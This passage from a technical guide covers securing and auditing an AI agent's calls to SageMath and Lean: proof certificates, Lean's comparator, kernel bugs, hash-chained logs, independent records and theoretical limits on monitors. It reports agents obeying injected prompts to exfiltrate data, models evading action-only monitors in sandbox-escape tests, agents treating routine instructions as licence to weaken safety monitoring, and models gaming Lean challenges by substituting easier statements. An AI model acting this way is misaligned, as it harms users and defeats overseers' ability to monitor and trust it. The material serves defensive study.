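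The harness has to compare the product of the factors with the number in the analyst's request. In the 10³⁰ case, the factors would multiply to the rounded number that SageMath received, so comparing the product with that number would hide the mistake. Since 1 times the original number would also pass the multiplication check, the harness also has to test whether each factor is prime, which can be done quickly.

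The harness can check a solution to an equation by substituting it into the equation. For example, the point (2, 2) lies on the elliptic curve y² + y = x³ − x because both sides equal 6 there. Substitution proves that the point is a solution but not that it is the only one.

The straight-line version of the curve fit has a more complete check. SageMath fitted a line to the logarithms of four measurements at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Subtracting the fitted values from the measured ones leaves errors of about −0.0139, 0.0193, 0.0031 and −0.0085. A line has the smallest possible sum of squared errors exactly when two sums are zero:

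- the errors: −0.0139 + 0.0193 + 0.0031 − 0.0085 = 0
- the errors multiplied by x: 0.0193 + 2(0.0031) − 3(0.0085) = 0

Both hold, so no other line fits these four points better by that measure. A direct fit of the exponential curve has no equally simple test, because a similar check can't rule out a better fit with quite different parameters. Neither check would reveal that the model had read the wrong column unless the harness took the measurements from the original file.

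#### A proof log for a problem with no solution

When a SAT solver finds a solution, the harness can substitute it into every condition. When the solver reports that no solution exists, there is nothing to substitute, so many solvers can write a *proof log* instead. This problem has two variables and four conditions:

```
p cnf 2 4
1 2 0
1 -2 0
-1 2 0
-1 -2 0
```

The log needs only two lines:

```
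1 0
0
```

The first line adds the conclusion that variable 1 is true. The checker tests this by assuming that variable 1 is false. The first condition then requires variable 2 to be true, and the second requires it to be false, so variable 1 cannot be false.

The second line of the log is an empty condition, which nothing can satisfy. With variable 1 true, the third condition requires variable 2 to be true and the fourth requires it to be false. The four conditions therefore have no solution.

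The checker repeats one simple kind of step, so it can be a much smaller program than the solver. The solver can stay in the sandbox, and even if someone tampered with it, it couldn't write a valid log for a false answer. But logs can be enormous. The basic reasoning that typical solvers use can't produce a short proof for the 20 pigeons and 19 holes, so an ordinary log would be as impractical as the search.

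### Answers that are expensive to check

Some answers have no convenient certificate. The elliptic curve above has rank 1. The point (2, 2) can be used to show that the rank is at least 1, but showing that no second independent point exists takes much more work. Counts are also difficult to check. If SageMath reports how many objects meet some condition, a list of them doesn't prove that SageMath found them all.

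For some large answers, such as the expansion of (w + x + y + z)¹⁰⁰, random testing is a good substitute. After SageMath returns the expansion, the harness can confirm that no term has a degree above 100, pick four random whole numbers between 1 and a trillion, and evaluate both the original expression and the expansion exactly. If the expansion is wrong, the two values agree with a probability of at most

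100 / 10¹² = 1 in 10 billion.

This bound holds because a nonzero polynomial of degree *d* equals zero at no more than a fraction *d*/*N* of the points whose coordinates come from a set of *N* values. The harness has to choose the numbers after SageMath answers, or a hostile program could return a wrong expansion that gives the correct values at those numbers.

Another option is to repeat the calculation in a second engine, but this check is less independent if the engines share code. SageMath passes many number theory problems to PARI/GP, so checking a SageMath result in PARI/GP might run the same routine again.

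XBP Europe's SageMath server, whose input filter blocks direct access to PARI/GP, has a tool called verify_claim for checking stated results. According to Glama, the tool tests a result through a series of methods called a "proof ladder" and returns its evidence with one of four verdicts: *proved*, *refuted*, *supported* or *undecided*. Separating "supported" from "proved" is useful because a formula that holds at a thousand test points can still be false. A harness could accept important results only if the verdict is "proved" and show the others to the analyst.

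The tool probably relies on SageMath for its own calculations, so a SageMath bug could affect both the answer and the check. The model also chooses which claim to submit. If the analyst asks for all solutions of an equation and the model submits only the claim that x = 2 is a solution, a result of "proved" doesn't show that the model has found them all.

### Lean's comparator

A Lean proof can serve as a certificate for almost any mathematical statement. Lean's *kernel*, a relatively small part of the software, checks every step of the finished proof. But people and models usually write proofs with tactics, which are programs that construct the steps while Lean builds the file. These programs can also do anything else a program can do on the computer.

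Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones, and recommends checking them with a tool called the comparator. Suppose the analyst wants a proof that addition of natural numbers doesn't depend on order. The analyst writes a *challenge* file, in which the word "sorry" stands for the missing proof:

```
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := sorry
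```

The model writes a *solution* file with the same theorem and a real proof. *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, describes what happens next:

1. The comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox made with landrun, which uses Landlock. The code can write only to the project's build folder and to the system's device folder.
2. In another sandbox, a separate program exports the compiled challenge to a plain data file.
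3. The comparator builds and exports the solution in the same way.
4. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the theorem, and every definition the theorem's statement uses, is identical in both exports.
5. It checks which axioms the proof uses.
6. It gives the exported proof to Lean's kernel.

The export is necessary because compiled Lean files aren't safe to read directly. Lean loads them straight into memory and follows the pointers inside them, so an attacker could craft a file that compromises the program that opens it.

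If every step succeeds, the comparator guarantees three things:

- **The solution proves the same statement as the challenge.** A model can't redefine addition and prove something easier under the same name.
- **The proof uses only permitted axioms.** Lean's three standard axioms are the usual choice. Lean turns "sorry" into an axiom of its own, so this check also catches unfinished proofs.
- **The kernel accepts the proof.**

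#### What the comparator has to trust

The comparator's trusted computing base includes its own code, landrun, the operating system and hardware it runs on, and at least one correct kernel. The analyst also has to trust the challenge, everything it imports, the project's build settings, and the soundness of Lean's logic.

The analyst mustn't build the solution before running the comparator, since code in the solution could rewrite the challenge. Even opening the solution file in a Lean editor might let that code run, because the editor runs tactics as it checks the proof.

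The sandbox protects secrets less well than it protects the check, because it lets the model's code read the whole file system. On the analyst's laptop, a malicious proof could still read the SSH key, so the analyst should run the comparator in a container or virtual machine that holds no credentials.

#### Proofs of the wrong statement

No checker can verify that the challenge matches what the analyst meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Some statements are much harder to inspect, such as a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem,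 though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

Challenges that leave a definition for the model to fill in are easy to cheat. Suppose the model must supply a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and the intended answer is "true" or "false". The model can supply the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof of equivalence trivial. The comparator's documentation therefore requires another check of such definitions, possibly by a person.

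A formal proof establishes a theorem if the formal statement is right, but it doesn't show that every step of the accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't match the written one.

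#### Mistakes in the kernel

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that an outdated copy of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug, which nanoda's current version had already fixed.

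Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) used this case to question the value of second checkers, and reported no known case in which one had caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted. Two days later, however, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. This is decent evidence for using a second checker, although a deliberate search found these mistakes, rather than false proofs that somebody had submitted.

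Lean's developers have since added checkers that have been proved correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. Its correctness proof, which assumes that standard set theory is consistent, rules out programming mistakes in the checker. A bug in Lean's compiler could still affect con-leche, so a second version, con-ron, uses Rust. Lean now also has a command that rechecks a project in a sandbox and can optionally run all the bundled kernels.

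These precautions mostly guard against a threat that hasn't appeared yet. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

### SafeVerify

*SafeVerify* is another tool for comparing a submitted Lean proof with a target statement. It has been used to check some solutions for the official leaderboard of PutnamBench, a set of competition problems. SafeVerify makes checks similar to the comparator's but begins after compilation, so users have to protect themselves from the code that runs while Lean builds the proof.

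| | Comparator | SafeVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with | Lean source files | Compiled Lean files |
| Protection during compilation | landrun sandbox | None, so the user needs a separate sandbox |
| Reads compiled files | Only inside a sandbox | Directly |
| Permitted axioms | A list that the user sets | The three standard ones, unless the user edits the script |
| Kernel | Lean's own, with optional others | Lean's own |

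Compiling in a sandbox protects the laptop from the build, but SafeVerify is still partly exposed because it has to open a compiled file that hostile code may have written. SafeVerify's developers adapted most of their code from lean4checker, and the Lean Language Reference warns that lean4checker has this weakness. SafeVerify is therefore better suited to catching false or incomplete proofs than to handling files from a determined attacker.

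### The Riemann hypothesis proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could have read that much in a day, but the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. It gave four reasons:

1. **The statement is right.** It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
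2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same export file.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers wrote a file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib. Two independent tools, the comparator and a comparison mode of con-leche, confirmed that it matched the theorem in Alpöge's code.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several independent checkers tested the exported proof.

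The communities describe the export as "inert", meaning that malicious code in the Lean files couldn't reach the checks. They don't mention a sandbox for the builds that produced the export. The agreement between dozens of builds gives some protection against one compromised machine, but it wouldn't have stopped malicious code from reading the files on every build machine.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the export takes up about 62 GB unpacked. Con-leche checked it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and nanoda took almost 28 minutes on 80. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time could not check the proof because it used a kind of definition they didn't support. A newer con-leche accepted it, and the communities' list the next day also included con-ron.

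A harness that relies on such checkers has to distinguish a refusal like this from both a rejection and a pass. Reporting it as a rejection might lead the model to discard a correct proof, and treating it as a pass could let a false proof through.

Alpöge found the proof with Claude, and Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code. This would be a serious conflict if anyone had to rely on the agent's report of the results. But Sutherland published the export, the logs and the commands, so anyone with about 50 GB of memory can run con-leche on the same file without using an AI system or building Alpöge's code.

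## Logging calls and reading the record

Anyone can repeat Sutherland's check of the Riemann hypothesis proof because Sutherland published the commands and their output. A harness can keep a similar record of each curve fit. If the analyst discovers in March that a stranger has been using the cloud credentials since December, that record may be the only way to tell which call exposed them.

### The record of one call

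The record should include the request that led to the call as well as the call itself. For the curve fit in a container with no network, it could look like this, with invented values and shortened hashes:

```json
{
  "number": 42,
  "time": "2026-12-03T10:15:07Z",
  "call_id": "c-7",
  "request": "Fit an exponential curve to measurements.csv",
  "tool": "sage_eval",
  "arguments": {
    "code": "import numpy\ndata = numpy.loadtxt('measurements.csv', delimiter=',')\nvar('a,b,x')\nfind_fit(data, a*exp(b*x), parameters=[a,b], variables=[x])"
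  },
  "engine": {"name": "SageMath", "version": "10.7", "image": "sha256:9c1e..."},
  "decision": {"result": "allow", "rule": "sage_eval in sandbox", "policy_version": 4},
  "files": [{"path": "measurements.csv", "access": "read", "hash": "41d0..."}],
  "hosts": [],
  "resources": {"seconds": 2.8, "memory_mb": 410},
  "result": "[a == 8.09, b == -0.70]",
  "previous_hash": "7be2...",
  "hash": "c05f..."
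}
```

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change. The analyst can use the file's hash to check whether measurements.csv has changed since SageMath read it. The image's hash identifies the whole SageMath installation. A version number doesn't, because two copies of the same version can contain different packages. The policy version helps the analyst work out whether a rule was already bad when the call was made, or was good then and changed later.

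The log needs to record each call's exact arguments, because a summary such as "ran a curve fit" would also describe a program that fitted the curve and copied an SSH key. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) found that the minimum audit fields in a draft internet standard for identifying agents include the action an agent requested but not the values that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient of an email.

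*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness that splits this record into at least three events: the permission decision, the start of the call, and its completion or failure. For a refused call, the harness records the decision and a cancelled outcome. If a huge expansion crashes the laptop, the log has a start event with no matching end, which identifies the calculation that caused the crash. A harness that wrote only one record at the end of each call would have no record of that calculation. The paper illustrates the design with three example workflows but doesn't measure its accuracy or speed.

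Some log entries deserve more trust than others. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, separates what software records as it happens from what somebody infers afterwards and what the agent reports about itself. The sandbox can record that SageMath read measurements.csv, but somebody has to infer that the header comment caused the call. If the model writes that it opened blank.csv on the laboratory's advice, the log proves only that the model wrote this.

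A log this detailed can attract attackers because it may contain secrets. If a SageMath program prints an SSH key, the key ends up in the log. Jin and colleagues therefore advise protecting log files as sensitive data.

### Logs from the harness, the server and the operating system

No single component has all the information in the example record.

| Log | What it covers well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
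| Harness | The analyst's request, the program text, approvals, refusals and the returned text | Files and hosts that the program used, and anything that ran outside the harness |
| MCP server | The arguments as they arrived, the engine's version, running time and errors | The analyst's request, approvals, and the model's other tools |
| Operating system | Files, new processes and network connections | The request, the reason for it, and calculations in memory |
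| Egress proxy | Destinations, and the contents of requests that it decrypts | Everything that doesn't use the network |

Comparing two logs can expose errors that neither shows alone. In one case, a client rounded 10³⁰ before sending it, so the server's log would have contained only the wrong number. If the harness had also logged the model's request before converting it, comparing the two logs would have shown where the digits changed.

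The operating system's log is the hardest for a program to avoid, but it is very large. A typical AgentBouncer task involved 28,000 requests.

### The semantic gap

Suppose SageMath runs this program on the laptop without a sandbox:

```
new = open('measurements.csv').read()
open('last_year.csv', 'w').write(new)
```

In simplified form, the operating system would log:

```
open    measurements.csv   for reading
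open    last_year.csv      for writing, erasing the old contents
write   last_year.csv      412806 bytes
```

The harness log contains the program text and the operating system log records its effects, but neither shows whether the analyst wanted last year's data overwritten. The analyst might have asked the model to install a corrected copy from the laboratory, or the header comment might have told the model to replace the file. The program and the system calls would be the same in both cases. Only the conversation would differ, and the reader would still have to work out which text the model was following.

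With a longer program, each log can also omit part of what the program did. If the program computes the second file's name while it runs, the full name appears only in the operating system's log. If the program changes every tenth measurement before saving, that log shows the number of bytes written but not the change.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, try to close the semantic gap by joining the two kinds of log. AgentSight uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. It copies the harness's messages to and from the model where they are unencrypted, and records system calls made by the harness and every process descended from it. It then connects a model's reply to later events in three ways:

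- by ancestry, since the harness started the process that acted
- by time, using a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply
- by matching file names, web addresses or commands in the reply with those in the system calls

A second model reads the combined record and looks for actions that don't fit the task. In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to build a project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model correctly identified the attack. Across three tasks, recording increased running time by an average of 2.9%.

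That takes little compute, but one detection is little evidence of how many attacks AgentSight would miss or how often it would raise a false alarm. Mathematical engines could also weaken the links. A SageMath program may open a file nine minutes into a calculation, far outside the time window. Docker starts containers from a background service, so SageMath in a Docker container may not count as a descendant of the harness.

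Monitoring a model's actions without reading its messages is becoming less reliable. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that recent models, when told to escape weak simulated sandboxes, more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions.

### Making edits detectable

A *hash chain* makes it harder to edit a log unnoticed. Each record stores the previous record's hash and its own. In the permission system that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, record number *n*, with contents *r*ₙ, has the hash

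*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, *r*ₙ),

where SHA-256 is a standard function for computing hashes. The first record has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value, which is the word "GENESIS" in the prototype from *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026). To check the log, a program recomputes every hash from the start and reports the first that doesn't match.

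Suppose record 42 shows that SageMath read the credentials file, and someone changes the path in that record to measurements.csv. The record no longer matches its hash. To hide the edit, the person has to recompute that hash and every later one, because each record contains the hash of the one before it. Anybody with write access to the whole file can do this. The edit is then detectable only if somebody else has a copy of the latest hash from before the change.

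Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for biological design, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so if someone deletes the last ten records, the remaining ones pass every check. The outside party therefore needs the number of records as well as the latest hash. *aiAuthZ* suggests publishing the hash in storage that prevents changes, or in a public log. Records added since the last published hash remain unprotected, so a harness that publishes every minute leaves far fewer records exposed than one that publishes every night.

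Removing a record breaks a hash chain, but *aiAuthZ* lets the operator erase the private text in a record without breaking it. It hashes a fingerprint of the text instead of the text itself, so the chain still passes verification as long as the operator keeps the fingerprint. The analyst could delete old measurements from the log and keep the evidence that a call took place.

### A second record that the agent can't write

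A hash chain protects log entries, but it can't reveal an event that nobody recorded, and a false entry gets a valid hash just as a true one does. The monitored process therefore shouldn't be able to write to the log directly. On the analyst's laptop, a SageMath program could delete the harness's log file or add entries to it, just as it could rewrite the harness's rules. Keeping the log on a separate machine, as Aner recommended for the Sage Notebook, removes that access.

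Routine instructions can create the same danger as hostile files. In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases in which its agents had taken such instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

*Hearsay* (2026) treats the harness as the adversary. A separate process, which the harness doesn't control, logs every request to the model and every reply. This outside record is hash-chained, and a public service timestamps its latest entry. Software then compares the record with the harness's own log in both directions. It treats anything found only in the outside record as an omission by the harness, and anything found only in the harness's log as invented or altered. The software has to exempt some text that a harness legitimately writes itself, such as an error message it returns to the model.

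Zhao reports a test with 28 inserted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the harness's own log detected none of them, while the outside record exposed all 28. The automatic comparison seems to make the difference. People or models given the outside record without it answered questions about the run no better than before, and they mostly cited the agent's own statements.

The outside record still covers only messages to and from the model. If SageMath sends data to an unauthorized recipient and prints two ordinary parameters, only the parameters appear in the record. The analyst would need the egress proxy's log to find the theft.

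#### What a log can prove

Zhao proves a general version of this limit. Suppose the analyst claims that SageMath never contacted an unapproved server in December, and the only evidence is the harness's log. The log could be identical whether SageMath made no such connection or made one that the harness didn't record. A rule that uses only the log must give the same answer in both cases, so it can't safely confirm the claim.

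One reliable entry for a forbidden address in the proxy's log is enough to refute the claim. Confirming it requires a record that would have caught every violation, so SageMath must have had no route around the proxy. When a necessary record is missing, Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the record that would have settled the question.

Zhao illustrates this with an invented law firm whose agent sends documents by email. The agent's log is signed and its hash chain is intact, but it lists three emails with attachments while the mail server lists four. The agent might have sent the fourth outside its logged path, someone might have dropped the entry from the log, or a person might have sent the email from the same account. The firm can't tell which, because its mail server records the account but not the program that sent the message.

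Records of approval need the same care. In another of Zhao's cases, the agent's log contains a user's confirmation in the chat window, but the permission server has no approval for that recipient and attachment. The confirmation shows only that someone clicked a button or that the agent recorded a click. So the approval for a SageMath call that sends a file should name the file and its destination, and a component outside the agent should store that approval.

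### Repeating a call

Jin and colleagues use *replay* to mean stepping through recorded events. Replay lets a developer find a fault, helps an auditor explain why an action did or didn't happen, and gives testers a sequence to compare with later versions of the harness. None of these uses requires running SageMath again.

Running the logged program again is a stronger check, because it tests whether the program gives the logged result. The curve fit should repeat well, given the same program, image and data, but other calculations may not. Some algorithms make random choices, though recording the random seed makes these repeatable. Parallel programs can add numbers in a different order, which changes the last digits, and a calculation near its time limit may finish on one run and fail on the next. If the program downloads a table from a server, the rerun may get a changed version unless the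 log includes a copy. A repeated deletion or email would take effect again, so the analyst should repeat calls only in a disposable sandbox.

A model's output is less repeatable than an engine's. The same conversation can produce a different program the second time, and the provider may have replaced the model by then. Rerunning the recorded programs in the harness reproduces what ran, but not the process that led the model to write them.

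An analyst may want to know whether a header comment caused the model to try to read the credentials. According to Wang and colleagues, finer logging can't establish this, because the log doesn't show what would have happened without the comment. They recommend logging each step and putting the remaining effort into making it possible to rerun a task with one input changed. The analyst could run the task 25 times with the comment and 25 times without it. If the model tried to read the credentials 20 times with the comment and never without it, the comment would be the likely cause.

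Published systems rarely combine these precautions. Wang and colleagues compared descriptions of agent-monitoring systems, and none mentioned protection against tampering. No benchmark in their catalogue tests a complete record from source to action, though their collection isn't exhaustive. They note that completeness is hard to test because a log has no record of what is missing from it. A developer can test for gaps by keeping a fuller reference log and comparing the two.

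### Logs at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI can export Codex logs of users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results, MCP server use, and network requests that Codex's proxy allowed or refused. The company's security staff use these logs alongside ordinary security software, which records that a process started or a file changed but not what the user wanted. When that software raises an alert about Codex, an AI agent reads the related Codex logs and gives the security team an analysis that helps them separate expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from real incidents.

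The events OpenAI lists would show that Codex called a SageMath server, but they don't include every file a local server opens. An analyst who installs SageMath as a local server still needs the operating system's log or a container that limits which files the server can open.

An AI agent that reads logs can also follow instructions injected into them, since tool results may contain the laboratory's header comment. Anthropic drew the same lesson from the Slack discussion of its phishing prompt. The log reader should therefore have no credentials and be unable to change anything.

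#### Security software and virtual machines

Many companies install *endpoint detection* software, which watches programs on employees' computers for signs of an intrusion. Companies evaluating Claude Cowork asked why this software couldn't inspect what Claude was doing. Claude's programs run in a virtual machine that isolates them from the rest of the computer, which also prevents the security software from inspecting them. From outside the virtual machine, all of Cowork's activity in it looks like a single process.

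Anthropic lets administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. A theft that takes a second would be over before anyone collected the log. A company could install a monitor inside the virtual machine, but a program that took over the machine's kernel could interfere with it. Monitoring the shared folder and the network from outside is safer, but doesn't show what happens inside the machine.

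A container shares the laptop's kernel, so a tool on the laptop can record SageMath's system calls. This is one reason for the analyst to choose a container. A company facing determined attackers may still reasonably prefer a virtual machine and accept weaker monitoring.

### Using the log after something goes wrong

Logs are most clearly useful for limiting the damage. If they show that the container never held the SSH key, the analyst can leave that key alone and replace only the credentials that SageMath could have read. Logs may also make people more careful, since they link each approval to an account. They probably do little to deter an outside attacker whom they can't identify.

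Ordinary records can also help improve the rules. OpenAI uses its logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks a request or asks the user, and which settings need adjusting. If the analyst's log showed that nearly every sage_eval call only read an attached file and fitted a curve, the analyst could add another narrow fitting tool and stop offering the full language for those tasks.

A log can't stop an action that has already finished, so preventing harm requires a check before the call runs, such as a policy or a real-time reviewer. The log may not reveal the harm afterwards either. Anthropic warns that once a malicious tool result has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call, and there is no later signal to find.

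That warning is a little too pessimistic when the log is detailed. In the Cowork theft, the destination would have looked normal, but a log of the account behind each request would have shown an unfamiliar account. Someone would have had to set up that logging before the theft, however. If an attacker uses the analyst's own account to send a file to an approved server, even the full record may look like the analyst's work.

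### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require logs from high-risk AI systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I. A 2026 amendment postponed the deadlines, partly because the technical standards were late.

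According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Developers of such systems (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*) and organisations that use them (the European Commission's *Article 26*) will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

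Most curve fits will fall outside these rules. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses such as exam scoring, sorting job applications, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery. A service that used a model and an algebra system to mark university exams could therefore need to keep logs, but the analyst fitting a curve on a laptop probably wouldn't.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets detailed minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, which must record details such as when each use began and ended and who verified the results. For other systems, it doesn't specify that logs must include exact call arguments or engine versions, or that a second record must be kept. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the article also doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs,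 outputs and tool calls won't be enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures arise from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight.

Standards may eventually settle some of this. In September 2026, Zhao found that an international standard for AI logging had reached its final draft and that a European one was awaiting approval. By October, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards meant to support the Act, and it covers quality management.

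## What the controls cannot settle when the engine is general-purpose

SageMath caused problems for the policy, the syntax filter and the log because it can run almost any program. Better engineering can fix some of these problems, and four theoretical results published between 1953 and 2000 help identify those it can't.

### Deciding what a program will do

No checker can correctly determine, for every SageMath program, whether it will ever open the credentials file. This follows from a theorem that Rice proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953).

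Rice studied programs that produce whole numbers. He considered any property that the full set of numbers has for some programs and lacks for others, such as containing the number 7. He proved that no method can correctly decide, for every program and in finite time, whether its set has the property. The theorem applies to SageMath if we count each file that a program opens as part of its output.

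In the proof, Rice builds a program that produces a few fixed numbers and then runs a second program. The combined program produces more numbers only if the second one produces any. A checker that could identify the set of numbers the combined program produces would therefore reveal whether the second program ever produces a number, and Rice shows that no method can do that for all programs.

A SageMath program could search the positive whole numbers for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and open a credentials file if it finds one. It will never open the file, because no counterexample exists. But to approve this program, a checker would need to rely on a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

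Banning endless loops wouldn't solve the problem, because Rice proved the same result for programs that finish on every input. A time limit on a single call narrows the question to what the program does with that call's data before the limit. If the harness stops SageMath after ten seconds, it can first run the program on the same data in a disposable container and record which files it tries to open. This answers the question if the program behaves the same way the next time. But the trial run itself uses a sandbox, which the checker was supposed to make unnecessary.

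The main reply to Rice is that a checker can be safe if it refuses every program it doesn't recognise as harmless, as a good syntax filter does, even though it will also refuse some harmless ones. Rice also noted that special methods would exist for particular functions. For example, it is possible to build a checker for programs that only multiply matrices.

Another option is to make the program's author do the difficult part, which is proving that the program obeys a rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes this approach, called *proof-carrying code*, in which the program comes with the proof and the computer checks it before running the program. A model could in principle write such proofs for its SageMath programs, but someone would first need to describe mathematically exactly how Python and SageMath behave. That would be a huge project, so this approach suits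 small languages better.

### Whether a permission can spread

Suppose the harness lets programs pass permissions to each other. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether anyone can tell in advance who might end up with a particular permission. They represented permissions as a table, which for the analyst's laptop might begin like this:

| | measurements.csv | last_year.csv | SSH key |
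|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | own, read | own, read | own, read |
| SageMath | read | none | none |
| Plotting tool | none | none | none |

A rule can check that certain permissions are in the table and then add or delete permissions, or create or destroy programs and files. For example, a rule might let the owner of a file give any program permission to read that file. A permission *leaks* if some sequence of rules puts it in a cell that didn't contain it before.

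Leaks aren't always bad, because the analyst may want to share a file. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted parties from the table before looking for leaks. After removing the analyst, one then asks whether SageMath and the plotting tool could gain access to the SSH key by themselves.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every set of rules and every starting table. Their proof turns the table into a computer. It uses a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape:

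1. Each program in the table represents one cell of the tape.
2. The permissions that a program has over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is currently reading that cell, the machine's state.
3. The rules carry out the machine's steps, and create a new program whenever the machine needs more tape.
4. A chosen permission leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state.

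No algorithm can predict for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so no algorithm can find every leak.

The model excludes general-purpose computing by design. The difficulty comes from the permission rules alone, so replacing SageMath with a narrower engine wouldn't remove it. The difficulty could affect a harness whose agents create other agents and pass permissions to them, but it doesn't affect the short policy for fit_curve, because none of that policy's rules changes a permission.

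The reply here is to use simpler rules. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which each rule makes only one change to the table, though they thought such systems too limited to be realistic. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected a mistake in the original proof of how hard this restricted problem is. Jones, Lipton and Snyder gave a more useful example, also in 1976. According to *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter on computer security, the time needed to settle the question in their system grows only in proportion to the system's size.

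A Purdue University lecture, *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, notes that the problem remains undecidable even if the rules can never take anything away. If the rules can't create anything, an algorithm exists, but it may be too slow to use. For example, a table with 10 programs, 100 files and 3 kinds of permission has 3,000 possible entries, and so 2³⁰⁰⁰ possible states.

Progent avoids such a search by requiring approval before permissions can expand. The analyst can also ensure that no SageMath program can trigger the rules that grant permissions.

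### What a monitor can stop

A harness can monitor a program as it runs even when it can't predict what the program will do. Schneider's main result in the same paper concerns monitors that observe a program's steps and stop it before it breaks a rule. The kernel's file checks and the egress proxy both work roughly this way.

Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only *safety properties*. A rule is a safety property if every violation involves a definite forbidden event at some point in a single run. "SageMath never opens the SSH key" is an example. So is "SageMath sends nothing after reading a private file", which requires the monitor to remember one fact:

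| What the monitor remembers | If the program reads a private file | If the program sends a message |
|---|---|---|
| No private file read yet | Allow it, and remember it | Allow it |
| Private file read | Allow it | Stop the program |

The proof relies on three limits on monitors. A monitor observes only one run, so it can't enforce a rule that depends on what the program would have done in another. It has no access to future steps, so it must stop a program whose steps so far break the rule, even if later steps would have corrected the violation. It must also act after a finite number of steps. Only safety properties can be enforced within these limits.

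The analyst would most like to enforce the rule that SageMath's output contains no information about the SSH key, but that rule isn't a safety property. Suppose two programs each read the key and print 0. One always prints 0, while the other prints the key's first bit, which happens to be 0. A monitor that records file reads and output would record the same thing for both, although only the second program leaks information. Distinguishing them requires knowing what each would have printed if the key had been different.

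Schneider's answer is to enforce a stricter rule. The rule in the table protects the key by preventing both programs from sending anything, which also blocks the harmless one. Flowsh can likewise block harmless programs because it treats opening a file as reading all of it. A monitor can also do more if it can hold actions back instead of only stopping the program, as Sandlock does with file changes.

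Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor sees every relevant step and that the program can't tamper with the monitor. A program may have many ways to send a message, and Schneider warns that some can be "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. SageMath has many such routes because it can call other engines and load compiled libraries. This is a strong reason to check network access in the kernel, which all of these routes pass through.

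Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's theory by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. The harness can stop SageMath after ten seconds, but it can't guarantee that the analyst will have an answer by then.

### Confinement and covert channels

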